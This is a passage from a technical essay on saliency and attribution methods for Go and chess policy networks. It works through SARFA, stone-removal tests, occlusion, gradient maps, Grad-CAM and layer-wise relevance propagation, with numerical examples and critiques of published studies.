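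$$D_{KL} = \sum_{a \neq \hat a} P_{\text{rem}}(s',a)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{rem}}(s',a)}{P_{\text{rem}}(s,a)}, \qquad K = \frac{1}{1 + D_{KL}}$$

$K$ is 1 when the rivals keep their relative shares and approaches 0 when the removal changes them drastically. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two measurements, an average that stays low if either of them is low:

$$S = \frac{2K\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

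Applied to the three-move example, the methods give these scores:

| Stone | Greydanus and colleagues, with logits | Iyer and colleagues | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, under attack | 0.5 | +1 | 0.39 |
| 2, threatens the group | 0.5 | 0 | −0.28 |
| 3, raises all moves | 1.5 | +1 | 0 |
| 4, protects the group | 0.5 | 0 | 0.33 |

SARFA handles stone 3 as intended, but only because of $\Delta p$. The relevance term is supposed to exclude pieces like stone 4, yet it lowers that stone's score just slightly, from 0.329 to 0.325. Removing stone 4 raises the defence from 73% to 88% of the rivals' combined probability, which gives a divergence of 0.067 and a $K$ of 0.94. Stone 4's score is 83% of stone 1's, slightly closer than the 81% in plain probability.

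The penalty becomes substantial only when $K$ falls to about the size of $\Delta p$. For stone 4, that would take a divergence of about 4, roughly the result of a rival move's share of the other moves' combined probability rising from under 2% to nearly 100%. This may have happened with the chess pawn that Puri and colleagues' map leaves out.

The penalty has no effect when removing a stone raises the logits of all rival moves equally. If removing a stone raises the logits of both $b$ and $c$ by 1, their relative shares stay the same, so $K$ is 1 and the stone scores 0.39, the same as the stone under attack. No formula based on the probabilities alone could tell these two stones apart, because raising every rival's logit by 1 has the same effect on the probabilities as lowering the logit of $a$ by 1.

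With Q-values, the scores also depend on the units. Chess programs may express a position's value in pawns or in hundredths of a pawn, and the formula has no setting for scale. If the values 2, 1 and 0 were in pawns, converting them and the changes to hundredths would give stones 1 and 4 the same score, 0.67, and stone 2 a score of practically zero. A policy network avoids this problem because softmax is already its last step and training sets the scale of its logits.

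### What SARFA does with opposing stones

Puri and colleagues state that $S$ lies between 0 and 1, but this is true only if $\Delta p$ is positive. For an opposing stone such as stone 2, the formula gives −0.28.

A harmonic mean is meant for positive numbers, so it can give badly wrong scores here. Suppose two moves are nearly tied, with logits of 2 and 1.9, and a third has a logit of 0. Removing one stone lowers the second move's logit to −4. The leading move's probability rises from 0.49 to 0.88, so the stone strongly opposed it, with a $\Delta p$ of −0.39. The second move also falls below the third, which makes $K$ only 0.34. The formula's numerator and denominator are both negative, so the stone receives a score of about +5.8, higher than any supporting stone can get.

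Anyone implementing SARFA must therefore decide what to do when $\Delta p$ is negative. Setting the score to zero keeps it within the stated range but makes every opposing stone look irrelevant. Using the size of $\Delta p$ without its sign would give stone 2 a score of 0.21 and make it look supportive. For Go, one could compute the score from the size of $\Delta p$ and then restore the sign, so that stone 2 scores −0.21. This also prevents the jump to +5.8, but the result is a different measure from the one Puri and colleagues tested.

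The omission did little harm for their purpose, because a map with one colour was enough to highlight the pieces that make a chess move work. Burwick and Ewig also wanted to show what competes with a move, which a map cannot do if it hides or mislabels opposing stones.

### One Go position and two chess tests

Puri and colleagues applied SARFA to one Go puzzle from an online collection, using MiniGo, a program modelled on AlphaGo and its successors. Four white stones threaten three black stones in the top left corner, and Black saves them by starting to surround the white stones. SARFA highlighted the four white stones and the black stones already around them. Greydanus and colleagues' method highlighted almost every stone on the board, while Iyer and colleagues' method highlighted only a few.

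The map makes sense to a player, but it is a single hand-picked example without numerical scores. The comparison is also hard to relate to a policy network, because Puri and colleagues don't say whether MiniGo's Q-values come directly from the network or from a search.

Most of their evidence comes from the chess program Stockfish, which searches through future moves. That probably explains why some maps highlight pieces that matter only later in a sequence. In one position, White sacrifices the queen by capturing on h7, and the map highlights the rook that will deliver checkmate after the king recaptures and the bishop that guards the king's escape square. The sacrifice fails without the bishop, which a search would reveal. A policy network would show the same dependence on the bishop only if it had learned to recognise the pattern in a single pass.

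Puri and colleagues tested whether the maps help people by showing 15 chess puzzles to 40 players rated between 1600 and 2000, roughly the level of good club players. For each puzzle, a player saw either no map or a map from one of three methods.

| Condition | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No map | 56.67% | 77.53 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 seconds |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 40.84% | 70.95 seconds |
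| Iyer and colleagues | 24.60% | 102.26 seconds |

Puri and colleagues give no margins of error. If the 600 answers were evenly divided, each condition had 150, and the gain of nearly 16 percentage points over the condition with no map would be almost three standard errors. This estimate assumes that all answers are independent, but answers from the same player are not.

The paper's description of its results doesn't match its table. It calls Iyer and colleagues' maps "marginally better" than no map, but players with these maps solved fewer than half as many puzzles as players without one. Players were also faster without a map, so the sentence is more likely to be wrong than the number. The paper also claims improvements of nearly 25% in accuracy and 31% in time over existing approaches, but the table shows accuracy gains of 32 and 48 percentage points over the two rival methods, and time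 reductions of 6% and 34%.

Even if the table's figures are right, the experiment measures only how useful the maps are as hints. Puri and colleagues computed each map for the move Stockfish had chosen, so a map that highlights the pieces involved in that move reveals part of the solution. Such a map could help a player even if it misrepresented how strongly the program's choice depended on each piece.

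In a test without puzzle-solvers, three players rated above 2200 marked the pieces that mattered for the correct move in each of 100 puzzles, and a majority vote settled which pieces counted. The dataset's web page, *Chess Saliency Dataset* (2020), describes the aim as comparing SARFA's output with what experts pay attention to. SARFA matched the experts' choices better than the two rival methods did. Its area under the curve was 0.92, which means that a marked piece would score higher than an unmarked one about 92% of the time. The figure stayed at 0.92 when Puri and colleagues removed a random piece that the experts considered unimportant, and when they removed one that SARFA rated unimportant.

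The same dataset provides the closest thing to a direct comparison with prediction-relevance. Puri and colleagues also ranked the pieces by $\Delta p$ alone and found that the full SARFA score agreed better with the experts. If $K$ were always 1, SARFA would rank the pieces of a position exactly as $\Delta p$ does, so the improvement must come from cases where removing a piece considerably changed the relative probabilities of the other moves. The improvement may not carry over to Go, where there are many more moves and a single stone may affect only a few of them.

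Huber and colleagues point out that a score can agree with experts without being faithful. Stockfish might depend on a piece that the experts overlooked, and a faithful score would then agree less with them. The experts also marked pieces only as important or not, without saying which ones counted against a move, so their answers can't be used to check whether a negative score is right.

### Later tests and criticism

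Atrey, Clary and Jensen raised a general objection to such maps in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019). They reviewed how researchers use saliency maps to explain game-playing agents and found the resulting claims often subjective and hard to prove wrong. They recommended treating a map as a source of hypotheses and testing each one by changing the game situation. For the MiniGo position, one could give the four white stones an easy escape and see whether the program still moves to surround them.

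*PVCFA*, an undated, self-published chess project by mrcMlnr, makes the narrower criticism that SARFA explains only the current move, not the whole line of play that follows. The project offers an alternative but reports no comparison showing that it is more faithful. This criticism matters less for a policy network, which outputs only probabilities for the next move.

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that SARFA was one of the two best of the five methods in the randomised-weights test. Huber and colleagues use that test only to rule out methods that don't work. Their more demanding test starts with a fully obscured screen and uncovers the pixels a few at a time, beginning with those the saliency map scores highest. If the map is faithful, the agent's output for its original choice should recover quickly.

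They ran this test on 1,000 situations from each of four Atari games and recorded the chosen action's Q-value, which depends heavily on how good the situation is overall, and its advantage, which is how much better the action is than the situation's general value. When they obscured the screen with black, SARFA had the best result for advantage in three of the four games. Its results for the Q-value were much weaker. None of the SARFA maps they examined highlighted the game's score display, while the other methods regularly highlighted it. The display is a good indication of how well the agent is doing but gives little information about which action to take.

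This is good evidence that SARFA separates reasons for an action from things that affect every action alike. However, the formula in Huber and colleagues' appendix gives $K$ as the divergence itself, without the step that turns a high divergence into a low $K$. As printed, the formula would give stone 1 in the three-move example a score of zero and stone 4 a score of 0.10, the reverse of what Puri and colleagues intended. This is probably a mistake in the description, but if the code contained it too, the results would apply to a different method.

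The results also depended heavily on what covered the screen. With random colours instead of black, SARFA did worse for advantage than an arbitrary ordering of the pixels in all four games. Huber and colleagues also tested a version of SARFA that made its own removals with blurred patches instead of black ones. This version did best in two games when random colours covered the screen, but when black covered it, the results fell to about the level of an arbitrary ordering.

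## What takes the place of a removed stone

A score for "the position without this stone" depends on what the network receives in the stone's place. Burwick and Ewig leave an empty point, the obvious choice in Go. A tester could also put a stone of the other colour there, hide the stone's colour, blank the region around it, or average the network's outputs over plausible boards. The score measures something different in each case and can vary widely.

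### One stone, five scores

In the three-move example with logits 2, 1 and 0, move $a$ attacks a weak white stone and has a probability of 0.665. Suppose that removing the white stone lowers the logit of $a$ to 1, and that replacing it with a black stone lowers the logit to −1, because Black then has nothing to attack. Suppose also that, among expert positions that match the rest of the board, this point holds a white stone in 60% of cases, is empty in 30% and holds a black stone in 10%.

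| What the network receives instead | Probability of a | Score of the white stone |
|---|---|---|
| an empty point | 0.422 | +0.243 |
| a black stone | 0.090 | +0.575 |
| a stone of hidden colour | 0.583 | +0.082 |
| a blank region, which takes two more white stones with it and lowers the logit of a to 0 | 0.212 | +0.453 |
| an average over the plausible boards | 0.535 | +0.130 |

Putting a black stone in place of the white one gives the highest score because it measures the difference between White owning the point and Black owning it, which is usually larger than the difference between White owning it and nobody owning it. The score for the blank region is a combined score for three stones.

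The hidden-colour row assumes a network trained to predict moves from incomplete boards. Its input would show that the point is occupied, and it would treat the stone as six times as likely to be White as Black, so its prediction stays close to the original. An ordinary policy network has never been given a stone of unknown colour and would need special training, which researchers have tried with a Connect Four network.

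An average over plausible boards measures what a stone adds to what can already be inferred from its surroundings. If the rest of the board made it 99% likely that the point held the white stone and 1% likely that it was empty, the stone's score would drop to 0.002, although the attack would depend on it as much as before.

### What deletion does to a Go position

Deleting a stone never leaves a chain without liberties. Enemy chains beside the vacated point gain a liberty, and chains elsewhere keep the ones they had. The stone's own chain may lose liberties that only the deleted stone touched, but each remaining part of the chain is next to the vacated point and so has at least one. Changing a stone's colour can leave a chain without liberties, since a white stone with white neighbours on all four sides would become a black stone with none.

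Deleting a stone still affects more than the point it occupied. It leaves the owner with one fewer stone and a move behind, as if they had once passed. Captures, passes and handicap stones make unequal stone counts common, so the count alone doesn't make the board unusual. But a value network's estimate for the owner should fall when a stone is deleted from almost anywhere on the board.

Removing a stone also affects the groups around it. Removing one from the middle of a chain can split the chain into as many as four. Removing a stone that separates two enemy chains lets them join, and removing one that helps surround a trapped group may let the group escape. A stone far from a weak group can therefore score highly for a move that attacks the group, since the group would no longer be weak without that stone.

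Deleting a stone occasionally makes the predicted move illegal. Most rule sets forbid a move that leaves the player's own chain without liberties, unless it captures something. Suppose Black can capture a white chain by playing inside it, on its last liberty. Deleting one of the black stones surrounding the chain gives White a second liberty, so the move captures nothing and becomes illegal. A program that sets the probability of illegal moves to zero then attributes the move's entire probability to the deleted stone.

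### The newly playable point

Removing a stone opens a point where neither player could move before. If the network gives that point a high probability, the probabilities of all the other moves fall, even when the stone had no effect on their logits.

In the three-move example, removing a stone that affects none of the logits, but whose point then receives a logit of 2, adds a fourth move as attractive as the first. The leading move falls from 0.665 to 0.400, and the stone scores +0.266. In general, if the existing logits stay the same,

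$$\rho_{\text{pred}} = p_a \times p'_e$$

where $p'_e$ is the probability that the vacated point $e$ receives on the altered board. A large $p'_e$ is quite likely in practice. Somebody chose that point for a stone earlier in the game, and in a fight the best point for one side is often the best point for the other.

This effect can only raise a score, and it can turn a negative score positive. The white stone that threatens the black group in the earlier example scored −0.122, because removing it made the defence less urgent. If its removal also opened a point with a logit of 2, the attack's probability would fall to 0.440 and the stone would score +0.225.

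The positive score does little to explain why the player should prefer this move, because a stone that occupies the best point on the board supports every other legal move in the same proportion. One could still defend the score, since the stone does leave the player with the second-best move.

SARFA counts only moves that are legal in both positions. A tester can do the same for prediction-relevance by dividing the move's new probability by $1 - p'_e$. In the example, $0.400/(1-0.400)$ restores the original 0.665, apart from rounding error, and gives the stone a score of zero. Comparing the logits of two moves that were already legal needs no such correction.

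Burwick and Ewig don't mention such a correction. Their formula doesn't specify whether the softmax sum includes occupied points, but this makes little difference because experts never play on them, so a trained network should give them very low logits. A point's logit can rise once its stone is removed. Since the correction can only lower a score, the blue stones in their two positions would stay blue. Some of the red ones, including stones of the white diamond, might fade or change colour if Black would want to play where they stood.

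The same effect complicates a measurement in *Comparative Analysis of Convolutional and Transformer Architectures in Go Policy Networks* (Hanke and Grotkowski, 2023), a student report from the University of Warsaw. Hanke and Grotkowski removed one stone from each of 100 random positions and measured how far from it the move probabilities changed, giving larger changes more weight. The average distance was 7.23 for a convolutional policy network, 7.77 for a transformer of similar size trained on the same games, and 8.72 for KataGo's much stronger policy network.

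Hanke and Grotkowski attribute the transformer's longer reach to its ability to draw on any point of the board. However, the network with the longest reach was convolutional, so the type of network can't be the whole explanation. Also, if a removal only opened an attractive point, half of the total change would occur at that point, at distance zero, and the other half would be spread over the remaining moves in proportion to their probabilities. The average distance would then depend on where the other good moves were. Hanke and Grotkowski's maps of individual logits are less prone to this problem. In the examples they show, removing a stone changed the convolutional network's logits smoothly around the gap, while the transformer's changed at single points, some far away.

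### Past boards and computed inputs

Burwick and Ewig could delete a stone by changing a single number. Most stronger networks receive the same stone in several parts of their input, so changing only one of them makes the input inconsistent.

AlphaGo Zero's input contains the current board and the seven before it, with separate planes for each side's stones, plus a plane for whose turn it is. If a tester deletes a black stone only from the current board, the earlier boards may still contain it. In a real game, a stone disappears only when the opponent captures it, so the network receives evidence of a capture that never happened. Because the network can infer ko bans only from past boards, it may also treat the point as forbidden to Black.

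Mandai and Kaneko (2018), in *Visualization of Neural Network Inference in the Game of Go*, therefore deleted each stone from all eight boards. They used a smaller AlphaGo Zero-type network that they had trained for the 9 × 9 board. Deleting a stone this way gives a consistent history if the stone was already on the oldest board. If the player placed it within the last seven moves, two successive boards become identical, as though the player had passed. If that stone also completed a capture, the captured stones still vanish, although without it they would have had a liberty left. There is no rule for choosing which history should replace the real one in that case.

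A tester who removes a stone should also recompute the inputs derived from the board position. KataGo's inputs mark chains with few liberties and chains that a ladder would capture. A ladder is a zigzag chase in which each attacking move leaves the fleeing chain with one liberty. It fails if the fleeing side has a stone in the right place along its path, perhaps on the far side of the board. Removing that stone makes the ladder work. If the tester changes only the stone's own entry, the ladder input still shows the chain as safe, and the stone may get a low score for moves that depend on it.

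The safest procedure is to delete the stone from the board and its history, then recalculate all the inputs. Changing one entry and leaving the others alone is still useful for measuring how much the network relies on that entry when the liberty and ladder planes still carry the same information.

How an empty point is represented depends on the encoding. In Burwick and Ewig's two stone planes, zeros mark an empty point. Hanke and Grotkowski's transformer reads the board as a sequence of symbols, with one symbol each for a white stone, a black stone and an empty point. To remove a stone from that sequence, one replaces its symbol with the one for "empty", which occurs many times on every board the network has processed.

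### Blanking a region

Occlusion came to Go from image recognition, where Zeiler and Fergus had moved a grey square across photographs. In the lecture slides *Visualizing the processing in the input*, Fleuret illustrates this with a 32 × 32 pixel mask that moves two pixels at a time. On a 224 × 224 pixel photograph, that would take 9,409 runs.

Pang and Ito (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Policy Networks of Computer Go*, occluded parts of the board in this way to find which of them matter to a policy network's prediction of the next move. They treated the result as a sensitivity analysis of the network's output. They also made pictures of what its intermediate layers respond to, and used these pictures to follow how a policy network changes during training. The longer version, Pang and Ito (2021), adds maps made with Grad-CAM, a backward method.

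A region score is coarser than a score for one stone. Moving a 3 × 3 window one point at a time, while keeping it within the board, takes 289 runs. If only one stone matters and removing it lowers the move's probability by 0.30, all nine windows that cover it show that drop. A natural way to colour the stones is to give each one the average drop over the windows that cover it. A stone on an adjacent point shares six of those nine windows, so it would score 0.20 even if the network ignores it. A diagonal neighbour would score 0.13. Deleting stones one by one avoids giving neighbours this false score and needs about 66 runs in a mid-game position.

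Removing a window of stones together is useful where several neighbouring stones play the same role, because it shows an effect that removing any one of them may not. But it also disturbs the position more. Removing a window of nine stones opens nine points for play, and each can draw probability away from the predicted move.

The result also depends on the values written into the window. Writing zeros into Burwick and Ewig's two stone planes turns the window into empty board, which leaves the input unchanged if the window held no stones. Maddison and colleagues' encoding has a separate plane that marks empty points, so zeros in every plane would describe points that are neither occupied nor empty. In a network that pads its input with zeros, such a region has the same values as the area beyond the edge of the board, and the test would measure the effect of removing part of the board.

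### A network trained to do without some pieces

In *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, Hammersborg and Strümke (2023) rejected removal tests for chess. They argue that taking away or moving one piece usually changes the nature of a position so much that it is hard to isolate what the piece contributed. They instead built a network that learns to predict moves from as few pieces as possible.

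Their system has two networks. A masking network reads the position and gives each entry in the 12 piece planes a probability of being kept. There is one plane for each type and colour of piece, so a chessboard has 768 entries. During training, the system draws a random number for each entry and sets the entry to zero if the number exceeds the entry's probability. The chess network then predicts the move from what remains.

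Both parts train together. Training penalizes wrong predictions and the sum of the probabilities, so the masking network learns to pass an entry only if it helps the prediction enough. A heavier penalty on the sum hides more pieces but usually makes the predictions less accurate. After training, the probabilities form the map, and a piece that almost always passes through counts as important.

Training a strong chess network from scratch would have needed millions of games, so Hammersborg and Strümke trained a new network to reproduce the move probabilities of an existing one. The map describes the new network, which may rely on different chess pieces than the old one even when it predicts the same moves. Hammersborg and Strümke do not give a figure for how closely the two networks agree.

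On chess puzzles, most of the maps highlighted the pieces a player would need to find the solution. In one exception, a mate in one for White, Black's king received a low score. Hammersborg and Strümke suspected that the network could predict the king's position, because a king and rook often stand together in the corner where it stood. When they moved the king to a less usual square, its score rose considerably. A predictable stone likewise scores low in the average over plausible boards. In another puzzle, the map gave a very low score to the bishop that had to make the winning move, and the network apparently failed to find the move.

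The method guarantees that the chess network never receives an entry the mask has set to zero, but information about that entry can still get through, because the masking network takes the whole position as input. It could learn to keep a certain pawn only when the king stands on a certain square, and the chess network could then infer the king's position from the pawn. Hammersborg and Strümke warn that their training may obscure information rather than remove it. They also found many versions of the system unstable during training.

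For Go, the 12 piece planes would become two stone planes with 722 entries. The map would still not replace prediction-relevance, because it has no negative scores and shows which pieces the network's whole set of move probabilities depends on, rather than the probability of one move.

### Unfamiliar boards

The usual objection to removal tests is that a network's prediction means little on a board unlike any it has trained on. Training fits a policy network to positions from real games. If deleting a stone leaves a gap that no player would have left, training has not determined what the network should predict for that board, and the change in its output may reflect the strangeness of the board more than the role of the stone.

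Mandai and Kaneko tested removals in 9,947 positions from 100 games. They removed the stone at the point that a backward method scored highest, and compared the effect with removing a random stone or the lowest-scored one. Early in the game, removing random or low-scored stones changed the value network's estimate considerably, while removing the highest-scored stone hardly changed it. They suggest that the early removals produced rare boards that were missing from the training data, and that the estimate moved erratically on those boards.

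Part of the difference may have a simpler cause. Their procedure removes nothing when the highest-scored point is empty, and most points are empty early in a game. They also report that any removal in the opening greatly changed the policy network's predictions, but they measured this by cross-entropy, which is above zero even if the predictions stay the same. If a network spreads its probability evenly over ten moves, the cross-entropy between two identical predictions is 2.3. Openings offer many reasonable moves, so cross-entropy can be high there even if the removals have little effect.

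A network that changes its prediction sharply when a stone is removed may be right to do so. Tian and Zhu (2015), in *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction*, note that one stone can drastically change the evaluation of a Go position, and a good network's answer should then change drastically too. Hammersborg and Strümke conclude from much the same fact about chess that removal is a poor test. Their conclusion is too strong for Go. Deleting a king in chess makes the game unplayable, but deleting a Go stone leaves a playable board that often resembles one in which the player had moved elsewhere.

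Prediction-relevance is usually read as showing how the network uses a stone on the real board, and an erratic prediction on a strange board is poor evidence of that. One reply to this objection is that prediction-relevance describes the network, not good play, and the network does assign the move that probability on the altered board. This supports the score as a description of the network's output, but it doesn't justify calling the stone a reason for the move on the real board.

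Testers can estimate how much of a score comes from the board looking unusual by deleting stones that should have no bearing on the move, such as single stones inside large, safe groups far away, and correcting for the newly playable point. If those stones typically score between −0.02 and +0.02, a score of +0.03 for a stone near the move deserves little trust, while +0.25 is hard to attribute to an unusual board. Testers could also move a stone to a harmless point instead of deleting it, which keeps the stone count the same. A high score under both methods is stronger evidence that the stone supports the move than a high score under only one.

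Mandai and Kaneko tested a search program by adding random noise to the input at a chosen point. They avoided deleting stones because that would have sent the search to very different positions. In 1,000 positions, noise at the points their backward method ranked highest changed the search's estimate of the result more than noise at random points did. Fractional stones are no more typical of a network's training data than missing stones are, but a small amount of noise keeps the input close to the original.

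Training on incomplete boards makes missing stones familiar to the network, but the test then explains a network trained to handle them, which may rely on different stones from the network that made the original prediction. Averaging over plausible boards keeps the original network and avoids strange positions, but gives low scores to stones that are easy to guess from their neighbours. Many stones in well-known Go shapes are easy to guess in this way, probably including those in the white diamond, where three of the stones make the fourth much easier to guess.

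## Scores computed backwards through the network

Computing a backward score doesn't change the board, so it creates no unfamiliar positions and opens no new points for play. One backward pass takes little computing, but it covers only one move. A mid-game position has roughly 300 legal moves, so scoring them all takes about 300 backward passes, whereas about 66 removal runs are enough to score every stone for every move.

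A network small enough to work out by hand helps to compare the methods. It reads two points of the board, whose entries $s_1$ and $s_2$ are 1 if the point holds a stone and 0 if it doesn't, and computes the logit $z$ of a single move:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ 2s_1 - s_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ s_2), \qquad z = 3h_1 - h_2$$

With both stones present, $h_1$ and $h_2$ are both 1 and the logit is 2. Stone 1 supports the move by raising $h_1$. Stone 2 opposes it in two ways, by lowering $h_1$ and by raising $h_2$. Removing stone 1 lowers the logit to −1 and removing stone 2 raises it to 6, so their removal scores are +3 and −4.

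### Gradients

The gradient is the rate at which the logit would change if one input entry changed slightly. To compute it, the backward pass starts with 1 at the output, multiplies by each weight on the way back to the input, and adds the results where paths meet. The network replaces negative sums in hidden units with zero, a step called a rectified linear unit (ReLU), and a path through a zeroed unit contributes nothing. In the small network, the path from stone 1 gives 2 × 3 = 6. The two paths from stone 2 give −1 × 3 = −3 and 1 × −1 = −1, which add up to −4.

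The gradient for stone 2 equals its removal score, but the gradient for stone 1 is twice its removal score. Without stone 1, the sum inside $h_1$ would be −1, which the ReLU replaces with zero, so the logit falls only half as far as it would at the current slope. The gradient measures only that slope, so it doesn't reflect the cutoff at zero.

Gradients also depend on how a network responds to fractions of a stone, which never occur in Go. A policy network trains only on whole stones, so training doesn't determine this slope. For example, the functions $s$ and $\max(0, 2s-1)$ both give 0 for an empty point and 1 for a stone, but their gradients at $s = 1$ are 1 and 2. Two networks could therefore agree on every possible board and still produce different gradient maps.

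Many gradient maps also discard the sign. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) define the score as the square of the gradient in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*. They point out that such scores explain a change in the output rather than the output itself. For a picture of a car, the scores show which pixels, if changed, would make it more or less of a car.

Gradient times input is meant to explain the output itself. It multiplies each gradient by the value of the input entry, so an entry scores highly only if it is present and the network responds to it. This changes nearly every score in a photograph, but on a board encoded as zeros and ones it leaves the stones' scores unchanged and sets the rest to zero.

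### Empty points

Suppose that the small network also reads a third point, now empty, where a stone would lower $h_1$ as stone 2 does:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ 2s_1 - s_2 - s_3)$$

The gradient at the empty point is −3. It estimates how much the logit would change if a player added a stone there. The estimate is exact here, because the stone would lower $h_1$ to 0 and the logit from 2 to −1. Gradient times input gives the empty point a score of zero. The gradient may be useful to a player, since an empty point can matter a great deal in Go, but it can't be used to rank the stones on the board because it describes the effect of adding a new one.

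When the input has a separate plane for each side's stones, every point has two gradients. At an empty point, there is one for adding a stone of each colour. At an occupied point, the first describes the stone already there, and the second describes putting an opposing stone on top of it, which is impossible in Go. Subtracting the first from the second estimates the effect of changing the stone's colour. A map that sums or averages the gradients across planes combines these different effects into one score per point.

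Whether gradient times input gives zero at empty points depends on the encoding. Maddison and colleagues' input has a plane with a 1 at every empty point, so empty points can receive nonzero scores. In Mandai and Kaneko's network, the plane for whose turn it is contains all 1s when Black is to move and all 0s when White is. Every point therefore receives a share for "Black to move" and none for "White to move", solely because of the numbers chosen to encode the turn. Burwick and Ewig's rim plane would also receive scores. A ranking of stones should list these shares separately.

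### Averaging over many gradients

In a deep network, small changes to the input switch many ReLUs on or off, so the gradient can vary erratically between nearly identical inputs. SmoothGrad reduces this variation by averaging. It adds random noise to every input entry, computes the gradient, repeats this for $n$ noisy copies of the board, and takes the mean:

$$\text{SmoothGrad}_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{r=1}^{n} \frac{\partial z}{\partial x_i}(x + \eta_r), \qquad \eta_r \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

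With noise of $\sigma = 0.25$, $h_1$ falls to zero in about 4% of copies of the original two-stone board, and the scores shrink slightly to +5.78 and −3.89. On a Go board, the noise also gives the empty points small input values for stones of both colours, some of them negative.

Integrated gradients average along a path instead. From an empty board, all the stones fade in together, and the method averages each stone's gradient over the stages from 0 to 100%:

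$$\text{IG}_i = x_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial z}{\partial x_i}(t\,x)\,dt$$

The scores add up to the logit on the real board minus the logit on the empty board. In the two-stone network both hidden units stay active throughout, so the result is again +6 and −4. It differs if $h_1$ has a threshold:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ 2s_1 - s_2 - 0.5)$$

The logit with both stones is now 0.5. The gradients are still +6 and −4, but $h_1$ is inactive until the stones are half faded in, so integrated gradients give +3 and −2.5. The removal scores are +1.5 and −4.

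A policy network has strong preferences about opening moves, so an empty Go board is not a neutral baseline. Suppose a corner point has a logit of 6 on the empty board and 5 in the present position. The scores of all the stones must then add up to −1, even if the corner is still the network's first choice. The scores correctly measure how the stones changed the move's logit since the start of the game, but that is probably not what someone asking about a local fight wants to know.

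### A test of gradient maps in Go

Mandai and Kaneko tested plain gradients and SmoothGrad on their 9 × 9 network. It has 16 residual blocks, which are groups of convolutional layers whose input is added to their output. They trained it on one position from each of 2,000,000 games that the program Aya had played against itself. To measure its strength, they played it against Pachi, another Go program, which ran 10,000 simulated playouts per move. The policy network alone won 13.4% of its games, the value network won 62.9% by looking one move ahead, and a search with 400 playouts per move won 91.0%.

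Mandai and Kaneko scored each point by adding up the absolute values of its gradients across all 17 input planes. Simonyan and colleagues had used the largest absolute gradient among a pixel's three colour channels. Both methods discard the sign, so the maps show which points the network is sensitive to, but not whether the stones there support or oppose the move.

For the policy network, removing the highest-scored stone changed the predictions clearly more than removing a random stone. The effect was large mainly from the middle game onwards. Plain gradients did about as well as SmoothGrad, which averaged gradients over 128 noisy copies of the input, with noise levels of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.25.

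For the value network, the stones that SmoothGrad picked had a larger effect as the noise level rose. Mandai and Kaneko suggest that a policy network depends so strongly on whether a stone is present that the noise disturbs it, which cancels the benefit of averaging. Few of the games lasted beyond 100 moves, so both comparisons provide little evidence about later positions.

These results are evidence that a gradient map's top-ranked stone tends to be influential. They don't test the rest of the ranking. They also don't show that the stone matters to the predicted move in particular, since the measure covered the probabilities of all moves and a stone could score high even if it affected only the probabilities of unlikely ones.

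Mandai and Kaneko also extended gradient maps to an agent that searches. A Monte Carlo tree search estimates the value of the current position $s_0$ by averaging the value network's estimates over the set $T$ of positions in its tree:

$$\hat v(s_0) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{s \in T} v(s)$$

If no captures occur, each later position is the current one plus some known stones. The gradient of the average is then the average of the gradient maps for all positions in the tree, after an adjustment for whose turn it is. Mandai and Kaneko used this shortcut even where the search included captures. The calculation also treats the tree as fixed, although removing a stone could lead the program to examine different lines. It explains the estimated result, so it doesn't show why the agent prefers one move to another.

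### Grad-CAM

The methods so far compute scores back to the input, but Grad-CAM stops at a hidden layer. *Grad-CAM* (2017) describes the result as a coarse map of the regions that matter for a prediction.

 It works in four steps:

1. Choose a move $m$ and a convolutional layer, usually the last one, with planes $A^1, A^2, \dots$
2. Compute the gradient of the move's logit with respect to every number in those planes.
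3. Average the gradients over each plane $k$ to get one weight, $\alpha_k$.
4. Add the planes together using these weights, and replace negative totals with zero.

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{361}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial z_m}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

The map gives a score to every point, including empty ones. Each number in a late layer depends on a large patch of the board, so a high score at a point doesn't mean that the stone there matters. The final step removes all negative scores.

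Pang and Ito overlaid Grad-CAM maps on the Go board to explain a policy network's next moves. How well such a map explains a particular move depends on the network's last layers, because step 3 discards location. Losing location does little harm with photographs, where a wheel is evidence of a car wherever it appears, but in Go the same shape can be decisive beside the move and irrelevant in the opposite corner. Suppose a filter responds equally to two diamonds, and the output layer gives a weight of 3 to the response near the move and 0 to the distant one. Multiplying each response by its own gradient credits only the nearby diamond, but Grad-CAM averages the weights and colours both diamonds equally.

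The problem is worse in a policy network that ends with a single 1 × 1 filter, which computes each point's logit from the hidden values at that point alone. If the filter has weights $w_k$ and a constant $b$, the logit of move $m$ has a nonzero gradient only at $m$, and $\alpha_k = w_k/361$. Before negative totals become zero, the map is then

$$\sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij} = \frac{z_{ij} - b}{361}$$

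This map is the network's logit for every point on a different scale, so it would be identical whichever move it was supposed to explain. Using an earlier layer avoids this exact result, but the averaging still discards location.

Current tools for chess networks offer the same methods. *Visualise Heatmaps*, a guide to the Python library lczerolens, demonstrates them on Maia-1900, a convolutional network that imitates human players. It computes gradient maps for the network's estimated chance of winning, and Grad-CAM maps for both that estimate and the logit of the network's first-choice move. One of the gradient maps averages the 12 piece planes, so the value on each square mixes 12 gradients, at most one of which concerns a piece that is actually there. The guide doesn't test whether the maps are faithful.

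### Layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP, which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, shares out the logit itself. The backward pass starts with the logit's value at the output, and each unit divides what it has received among the units below it. Under the basic rule, the shares are proportional to what each lower unit contributed to the sum:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k} + b_k}\, R_k$$

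Here $a_j$ is the value of unit $j$, $w_{jk}$ is the weight from $j$ to $k$, $b_k$ is the constant that unit $k$ adds to its sum (its bias), and $R$ is relevance.

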